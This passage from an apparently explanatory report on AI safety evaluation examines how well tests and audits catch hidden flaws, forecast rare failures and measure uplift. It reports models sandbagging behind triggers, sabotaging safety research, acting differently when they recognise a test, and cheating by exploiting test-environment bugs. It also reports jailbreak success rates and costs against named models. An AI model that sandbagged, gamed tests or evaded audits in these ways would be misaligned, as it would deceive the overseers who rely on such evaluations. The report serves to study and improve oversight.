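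Examples that were often wrong recovered less of the hidden ability, no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that the method may be unreliable for abilities beyond those of the people who write the examples. Their models were also small, and the researchers knew that each one was hiding an ability. The experiment measured how much of that ability testers could recover, but not whether they could tell a model that hides an ability from one that lacks it.

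### Blind auditing studies

Later studies gave testers a mixture of flawed and sound models. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and two partners ran a game about sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The red team could also give any model harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

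In 160 person-hours without training the models, the testers caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. They then had another 80 hours in which they could train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Training on one correct example restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't show which models were. This matters less for the claim about M, because the developer needs to know what M can do, not whether it was sandbagging. Testers can train every copy and use the higher score. If the training teaches M something new, they will overestimate what the released version can do, which is safer than underestimating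 it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried an easier case in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to conceal it, and added two sound versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them into a summary and average scores. Testers of M could miss a rare failure in the same way if they look only at averages.

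*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human testers with an AI investigator so that the exercise could be repeated many times. Its 56 models each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best extra tool.

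Earlier efforts found more. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective in a 2025 auditing game, and Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. But the flaws and tools differed, so the rates aren't comparable.

An uplift claim also depends on the research behind it, which AI agents increasingly do. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert played an AI that sabotages safety experiments, and produced ten honest research records and twelve sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors then carried out 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of working time and help from AI models.

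| Study | Planted cases caught | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging game, before training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Overt saboteurs, researcher with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Hidden behaviours, AI investigator | 35.5% to 58.0% of runs | No sound models included |
| Sabotaged research, human auditors | 51% of audits | 31% of audits |

Catching three of three gives a 95% interval for the detection rate of 29% to 100%, so the best result in the table is compatible with a mediocre test. In the sabotage study, a clean audit at the rates shown provides only half a bit of evidence that a record is honest. If the auditors flag every record they think has at least a 30% chance of sabotage, they catch 82% of the sabotaged records but also flag 73% of the honest ones. The detection rate is much higher, but a clean audit still provides only 0.6 bits.

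Auditors who suspected sabotage often couldn't say what it was. They fully identified the planted flaw in 17% of their opportunities, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32%, but its lead over the human auditors was within the statistical uncertainty. Auditors could also find one flaw and miss others. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none found the other two.

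Pooling all the human audits of a record would raise the average score from 21.9% to 47.0%, with half credit for partial answers, if someone could always pick out the correct diagnosis. Shenoy and colleagues didn't test a way to pick it out.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A detection rate from planted flaws applies to M only if M's own flaws are about as easy to find. The studies suggest they could be easier or harder. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models to fool the testers, so accidental flaws might be easier to catch. But testers may recover an ability behind a password more easily than one a model hides because of its own goals. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a behaviour changes a small part of the network that researchers can often interpret, which may make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones.

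How researchers plant a flaw strongly affects whether a test finds it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in several ways, and the investigator's average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Some tools that helped on the easier models made the investigator worse on the harder ones, so a developer who checked its tools only on easy models would have chosen badly.

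*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows the same dependence for a statistical check that looks for unusual patterns in a model's answers. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the check caught at least nine in ten runs in which the underperformance depended on a trigger, but in one condition it caught only 2 of 11 runs in which the model underperformed evenly. At a 90% detection rate, a pass would provide about 3.2 bits of evidence against trigger-dependent underperformance. In the condition with 2 of 11 detections, it would provide about 0.1 bits against even underperformance.

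A developer who doesn't know which kind of flaw M might have should therefore use the lowest rate among the plausible kinds and report which kinds it tried.

Natural flaws would make better controls, but Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few natural cases in which testers failed to elicit an ability. M's developer could run its current tests on older models whose flaws came to light after release, using testers who don't know the history. The results would still make the tests look somewhat better than they are, because a flaw that somebody has already found is probably easier to find than one nobody has.

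### Errors in grading

A campaign can make an unsafe model fail and still produce a clean result if the grader misses the failure. If the campaign gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and the grader catches 70% of those answers, q1 falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With q0 still at 0.1, a clean result provides 1.3 bits of evidence instead of 3.2.

This correction applies only if the testers measured the 90% with a more reliable grader, for instance people who knew what the planted flaw looked like. If the same grader scored the positive controls, the 90% already includes its mistakes. Repeated failures can also make it more likely that the grader catches at least one. If a campaign produces three harmful answers, the chance that the grader misses all three is under 3% if its mistakes are independent, but stays at 30% if it misses them because they share an unfamiliar style.

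Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a less obvious error. When a grader can't score an answer, some systems record that the attack failed. Noumi and colleagues argue that this biases every later figure, and that the bias comes from mishandling the most evasive and severe answers. Suppose M gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are harmless and 50 can't be scored. Counting all 1,000 as harmless gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If half of the 50 unscored answers are harmful, the true rate in this sample is 2.5%. Testers should report unscored answers separately and have people read them.

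Noumi and colleagues show that a second grader stops helping once its errors correlate with the first grader's. Such correlation is a real risk when both graders are versions of one model.

Sometimes it is hard to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment, more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

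METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

If a safety claim had set its limit at 20 hours, the model would have passed on the first estimate and failed on the other two. Testers could face the same choice with M. If M finds the answer key to the questions about stage three, a correct answer doesn't show that it could help a novice, but marking the answer wrong doesn't show that M couldn't have worked it out without the key. The testers have to fix the environment and ask again.

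### Models that recognise a test

q1 also falls if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and a positive control may not reveal the drop. Kaur points out that if the control behaves the same everywhere but M doesn't, the measured q1 will be too high for M. Suppose a campaign catches 90% of controls, but an unsafe M would recognise half of all campaigns and behave perfectly in those. The true q1 is then 45%, and a clean campaign provides 0.7 bits of evidence.

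Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of this ability, notes that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on training models to avoid covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' mentions of being tested rose sharply during training that aimed only at better capabilities. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that the models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and fewer when they added it. Some of the good behaviour in the tests therefore depended on the models recognising that they were being tested.

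Counting such mentions is a poor way to measure recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives results from the UK's AI institute for two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt to do so | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A tester who counted only mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests. The second row also needs a false-alarm rate, because a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%. Low counts of mentions in other studies are hard to interpret too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few mentions in its own tests, but considers it likely that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so.

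Evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one study in which mentions of testing had little effect on open-weight reasoning models, and another in which they made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. It also cites an experiment in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, though they never mentioned being tested. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the test, so a developer can't apply a correction taken from somebody else's experiment.

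Some tests remain informative even when M recognizes them as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by the test environment. If M suspects a test whenever anyone asks about T, it will also suspect one when a real novice asks, so the test still predicts what the novice will get. If M notices something artificial about the tester's software, the test no longer predicts what the novice will get.

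*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that if future models misbehave much less, it might worry that they have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, fewer observed failures could be a worse sign, and only a test with a known detection rate could show whether a model misbehaved less or was better at hiding it.

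### What would settle the matter

An outside group could settle much of this question by planting flaws of several kinds, by several methods, in some copies of M itself. The developer's testers would then run their normal tests blind, with their normal graders. For each kind of flaw, the group would publish the number of flawed copies, the number caught and the number of false alarms. About 100 flawed copies of each kind would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 75%.

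The outside group should publish the results because testers may not report everything they catch. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recommends reporting a false-alarm rate beside the detection rate, and its model of audits assumes that reviewers with little independence report only 60% of the faults they catch. At that rate, a test that caught 90% of faults would reveal only 54% of all faults to anyone else.

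The group would also mix test conversations with real ones and ask M and the flawed copies to identify the tests. If M does this better than the copies, the test probably catches flaws in the copies more often than it would in M.

Developers could check over several releases whether a test catches natural flaws at the same rate as planted ones. If it catches 90% of both, testers should find about nine natural flaws for every one that users discover after release. If users keep discovering as many as the testers did, the planted flaws were too easy, and the developer should give a pass less weight.

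## What survival says about inputs nobody has tried

Even a test with a known detection rate covers only the inputs somebody sent. Suppose a developer sends M 1,000 different requests for T, and experts find nothing usable in the answers. By the rule of three, M fails on at most 0.3% of similar requests. But after release, people may send a million requests, including kinds the developer never tried, and a few of those people will be looking for weaknesses. The evidence so far suggests that clean results predict a model's behavior fairly well on more inputs of the same kind, but poorly on inputs from people trying to break it.

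### Forecasting the worst prompt

A prompt that M refused once might still get usable instructions one time in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every test prompt, then use the largest estimates to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

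The forecast depends on a regularity among the most effective prompts. If the elicitation probability is written as 10^−k, then k = 4 means one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the worst prompt's k by roughly the same proportion. In this invented example, the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others by shrinking k by a third each time.

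| Number of prompts | k of the worst prompt | Chance that it works on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the forecast, 100,000 prompts would probably include one that a patient user could get to produce a failure in an afternoon.

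The full method uses more than two points:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, **ψ = −log(−log p)**, which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, **log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b**.
4. Follow the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, where n is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert that score back into a probability.

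The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, one of which, the Gumbel, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores have this shape and don't test this separately for each forecast.

Researchers tested the method on four Claude models that are now old. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 hazardous substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

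Forecasts that are too low matter most, because they make a developer overconfident. The size of the worst errors is also a concern. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000.

Part of the problem is that most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute but can be extremely small. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The probabilities in this experiment were higher, which left less room for error. A forecast can't exceed a true value of 50% by more than a factor of two.

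The method also did well on ordinary prompts. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to grab power or try to avoid shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by about 15% on average. When no test prompt had pushed that chance above one half, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently in real work than in a made-up quiz.

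Testers can use the forecasts to plan searches. A tester with a fixed budget, for example, might have to choose between generating many prompts with a cheap model and generating a few with a better, more expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option was better in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

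A developer can't use this method to support a claim of "never". The formula gives a probability above zero however small k becomes, and that probability keeps rising as people send more prompts. If M never gave usable instructions, there would be no elicitation probabilities to fit. A developer can use the method only as a warning that a model with a clean record will probably fail at a larger scale, because small chances add up over enough prompts even if no single prompt is effective.

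Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but they couldn't check this. They assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to refusals. Both assumptions are doubtful for people who want help with T.

### Test prompts and real conversations

Models can distinguish many benchmark prompts from what people type. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It classed traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. The traditional evaluations included coding benchmarks made mostly of synthetic examples, which may be unusually easy to spot. The gap also measures how recognisable the prompts are, and a model could recognise a test prompt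 but still answer as it would in real use.

OpenAI's remedy is to test new models on recent conversations with earlier models. A program deletes the last answer from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count how often the replacements are harmful or deceptive. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

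Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether simulating deployment leads to better forecasts. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across all the releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. They also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test prompts, which OpenAI had collected because earlier models failed on them. In the 13 cases where both methods gave a forecast and the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12. The usual prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

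Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour about as well as a simple baseline, which assumed they would match the previous model's. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, beating the baseline in 8 of 11 cases. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, but the baseline would probably correlate highly too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others.

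The simulation's largest error was a factor of 21. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulated tools had matched the real ones perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users typed had a fairly small effect on the forecasts' accuracy.

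That is encouraging for ordinary use but weak evidence about misuse. People who want help with T are rare in past conversations, and they change their requests when M refuses. The simulation regenerates only one answer, so it can't follow a user who keeps trying. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The company therefore recommends keeping adversarial tests alongside the simulation.

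OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An independent group without access to private data could therefore check a developer's claims about common misbehaviour reasonably well.

### Counting behaviour seen only once

Forecasting from known failures doesn't help with kinds of behaviour that haven't appeared. Ecologists surveying rainforest insects have a related problem, because their catch never includes every species. They estimate how many species they missed from the number they caught only once. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software and checks for errors. A "species" here is a type of behaviour, such as a particular path through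 the code.

The central formula takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a tester has run n tests, sorted every result into a type, and found f₁ types that occurred exactly once. Pick any of the n tests and imagine that it had come last. It would have revealed a new type only if no other test produced that type, which is true of f₁ of the n tests. So the chance that another test reveals a new type is about

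**f₁ / n**

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 12 types have each occurred exactly once in 10,000 tests, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Strictly, the argument gives the chance for the last of the 10,000 tests rather than the next one, but with so many tests the difference is negligible.

Böhme uses the estimate to put an upper limit on the risk that remains after a run with no errors. If no test has exposed an error, and the tester would recognise an error as its own type, then the first error will be a new type. So the chance that the next test exposes an error is at most the chance that it reveals a new type, which is about 0.12% here. This partly answers the software researchers Hamlet and Taylor, who, by Böhme's account, argued that even a year of fuzzing without an error gives no confidence that the program has none.

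For 10,000 independent clean tests, the rule of three gives a tighter upper limit of 0.03%. It therefore limits M's failure rate better than the Good–Turing estimate does, but that estimate is still a useful warning sign. If M still does something new about once in 830 tests, the testers haven't seen everything it does. An estimate of zero wouldn't show that they had, because it means only that every type of behavior found so far has occurred at least twice.

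To apply the formula to M, someone has to decide what counts as a type of answer. If every difference in wording makes a new type, almost every type occurs only once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only types are "refusal" and "harmless answer", the estimate soon drops to zero. A sensible scheme might sort answers by the stage of T they concern and the kind of help they give. The limit also fails if the grader files a usable answer under "refusal", because that answer is then not counted as a new type.

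Böhme tested the method by fuzzing six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the runs got longer. The method can also estimate how many more tests a program needs before the chance of a discovery drops below a chosen level, such as one in 100 million. This would help a developer decide whether to test M for another week.

### When the search adapts

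The derivation works only if each test was equally likely to come last. An adaptive search violates this condition because it chooses later inputs based on the results of earlier ones.

Suppose a program sends 10,000 random prompts to M and finds 12 types of answer that each occur only once. It then sends 50 variations of each of the 12 prompts that produced them, to look for worse answers. If all 12 types appear again and no new type does, no type in the combined record of 10,600 tests has occurred only once, so the estimated chance that a new random prompt produces a new type of answer falls from 0.12% to zero. But the tester has learned nothing about the rest of M's behaviour, and the actual chance is still about 0.12%.

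The bias can also make a search look slower than it is. A program may spend thousands of prompts on familiar regions and then find one where half of the answers are new. The estimate averages over the whole run, so it will be far below 50% when the search becomes productive.

The fuzzer in Böhme's study was adaptive too, and the estimates still became more accurate as it ran. Böhme calls the study preliminary and sketches ways to correct the bias. Results from one fuzzer on six programs aren't much evidence about language models, where an attacker can change direction completely after a single revealing answer.

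A cautious developer could set aside part of the budget for prompts drawn at random from a fixed source and use only those to estimate the failure rate, which would keep the estimate unbiased for that source. The rest could go to an adaptive search, which would be free to try whichever prompts seem most likely to cause a failure.

Even an unbiased estimate covers only the inputs its search method can produce. A fuzzer that never produces a certain kind of file can't be used to estimate how the software handles such files. Likewise, the testers of M can't estimate how it handles kinds of requests that their program never writes. The best check is to let somebody else test M.

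### What other testers found

In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of the nonprofit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried three attacks that had taken roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work, and these succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

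A developer who had sent the model 10,000 direct requests could have reported an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. That bound would have been correct for direct requests but more than 3,000 times too low for the requests an attacker would send. The quickest attack had already been published for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged, so a single test of known attacks would have exposed the problem.

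In July FAR.AI compared four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what it would cost an attacker with FAR.AI's automated toolkit to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity.

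| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cybersecurity, $58 for every area tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

The same several hundred thousand prompts therefore produced very different results on different models. FAR.AI is cautious about the two models that withstood them. It tried a representative set of attacks, held some back, and based its headline figures on a low-effort attacker. It adds that for some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

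Other testers had already broken one of the two. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. Some worked over long tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says it worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

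UK AISI lists no post about these safeguard tests, so the finding rests on OpenAI's account. But OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, and the result fits earlier ones. The news site The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version.

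The two results on GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with each other. FAR.AI ran an automated search that needed little skill. UK AISI's specialists could see the wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the program that monitors answers, and the labels that its classifiers assigned in real time. A real attacker would see none of this. OpenAI also changed the safeguards between rounds, so the two groups probably tested different versions. "GPT-5.6 Sol held" is true of one tester with one method and budget in July 2026, and is misleading without those details.

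The date of a test matters because attackers' tools improve. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that survived every known attack in January would have faced a new one a month later, even if the model had not changed.

### What it costs to break a model

The time needed to break a model is more informative than a record of which models withstood attack. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Testers still broke every system, so a table of passes and failures would have shown no progress, even though breaking those models took about 40 times as long. Davies also found that more capable models were hardly any more resistant, with differences in capability explaining only about 10% of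 the differences in resistance.

A cost estimate is also easier to refute than a vague promise. "Nobody with this toolkit can find a universal jailbreak for M for under $14,000" specifies a method and a cost, so anyone who finds one for less with the same toolkit proves it wrong. The developer can report how the cost changes between releases.

Only the first attacker pays the full cost of finding an attack. If somebody spends $14,000 to find one and publishes it, and 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it, the cost is $14 per user. An attacker needed only 15 minutes to reuse an old attack against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cost of finding an attack is therefore a poor guide to what a novice would have to spend, unless the developer can quickly find and block published attacks. DeepSeek can't fix copies of its model that people have already downloaded.

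Costs are also hard to compare across methods. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at a dollar an hour, that is 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000, yet UK AISI's specialists often needed only hours. The best attack from OpenAI's search succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark before the company added safeguards, and on none afterwards. This result shows that OpenAI had dealt with that attack, but not how many others remained or what the next one would cost to find.

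A developer who reports that M survived should therefore publish the hours or money spent, the testers' skill and access, the version of M, and the date. The total should include failed attempts. If 200 people spend 20 hours each and one succeeds after 3 hours, reporting only those 3 hours makes M look much weaker than reporting one success in about 4,000 hours. Both figures are useful, because a lucky or talented attacker needs only 3 hours.

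### Registering forecasts before release

Developers could find out how well clean results carry over by making forecasts before a release and scoring them afterwards. Williams and colleagues came close to doing this with GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but only after updating their method, which they did when the model was already public. OpenAI also scored its own forecasts.

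Such a check can easily fail if the developer changes its method. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol will break its harassment policy. It published similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but has since changed its method so much that it can't fairly compare them with what happened. A developer that registers a forecast also needs to register how it will measure the result, including the graders, and to keep that measure running even after building a better one.

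The developer of M could register two forecasts with an outside group. In the first, it would use the most effective test prompts to predict how often M will give usable instructions in the first million requests related to T. In the second, it would predict how many hours outside testers with specified skills and access will need to find a universal jailbreak. The outside group would then sample real conversations, run a public challenge, log every participant's hours, and publish the forecasts' scores. If the developer changes M's safeguards in the meantime, the group should also score the forecasts against the version they were made for.

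Each forecast should include an upper limit that the developer is 90% confident the result won't exceed. Over 20 independent forecasts, about two results should exceed their limits. If six or more do, the developer was probably overconfident, because chance alone would produce that many only about 1% of the time. The group should also check whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming each model will fail as often as the last one, since Williams and colleagues' forecasts were no more accurate than that assumption overall.

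The forecasts for ordinary use will probably be more accurate than those for deliberate attacks, because ordinary users change their habits slowly, while attackers change their methods as soon as one stops working. If this holds across several releases, developers can rely on samples of real conversations to estimate accidental harm. To estimate misuse, they would have to keep paying skilled outsiders to attack M for as long as people can use it.

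## Whether tests of a model show what it adds to a person's ability

Someone who could forecast M's answers perfectly would still not know whether those answers help anybody finish T. The uplift claim is about people, but most of the evidence that developers publish comes from tests without novices. To draw a conclusion about uplift from such tests, a reader has to assume something about how novices would use M.

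### From a benchmark score to a novice's success

| Evidence | What testers observe | What a reader must assume about uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether M answers a fixed set of questions correctly | The questions cover what stops novices, and novices can get the same answers and use them |
| Expert probing | Whether specialists who question M find its advice accurate and useful | Novices would ask similar questions and notice M's mistakes |
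| Randomised trial | Whether people with M finish a task more often than people without it | The participants, the task and the access to M resemble those in the claim |

According to *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a new benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. Testers can rerun the benchmark on every new model for a fraction of that, but researchers might manage a large trial only once a year.

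A low benchmark score is stronger evidence for the claim about M than a high score is against it. If M can't answer questions about stage three even with good tools and expert prompting, it probably can't teach it to a novice. A high score shows that M has the knowledge, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. As models approach full marks, fewer of them score low enough to support such a claim.

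Experts who probe M can overestimate or underestimate how much it would help a novice. A specialist who corrects M's mistakes will find it more useful than a novice would, but may also see no value in a plain explanation that would get a novice past an obstacle.

SecureBio suggests looking for "correlates of uplift", modelled on the immune markers that researchers use to predict whether a vaccine will work. After a trial, researchers would find the points where participants got stuck, write benchmark questions about those points, and check whether a newer model answers them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula for the same purpose:

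**U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ**

Here U is the uplift ratio, each B is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. Developers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a limit.

There are too few trials to estimate the weights. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations with people. Only five of them report a ratio, and the tasks differ. The ratios are also noisy. A trial in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1, but a later trial of the same model, on a task with the same description, gave 1.5.

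### How to design an uplift trial

Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least three conditions: people working without the model, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Comparing the first with the third gives the uplift, and comparing the second with the third shows how much the person contributes. If the model alone does as well as people with the model, the person's skill hardly matters, and testers can learn most of what they need by testing the model alone. This is more likely for digital tasks, which the model can carry out itself, than for tasks that require physical work.

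The comparison group should have search engines, documentation and whatever else people normally use, because the test would exaggerate the uplift without them. Keeping this group from using AI takes some effort now that search engines show AI summaries.

The natural outcome to measure is whether people complete T, but researchers can't ethically ask anyone to complete a hazardous task, so they need a harmless stand-in, or proxy task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks by features such as complexity and the expertise they require, then checking that results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of good prediction, which leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. In their appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%. They present the details as an example that still needs validation.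 Even with a well-validated proxy, experts must still judge whether results on safe tasks apply to T.

Publishing the plan for a trial can also reveal too much. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national AI institutes keep a secure register, where independent reviewers would check each plan before data collection begins.

They also want larger trials, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Their example is a fivefold increase in the success rate, so if 5% of novices succeed unaided, 25% succeed with M, a gain of 20 percentage points. A developer who promises that M adds at most five points needs a much larger trial.

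### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind at the time. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received goals but no instructions.

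The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI. The researchers relaxed the success criterion for one task after the trial, but before they knew which group each participant was in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the work but had no authority over the design.

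| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

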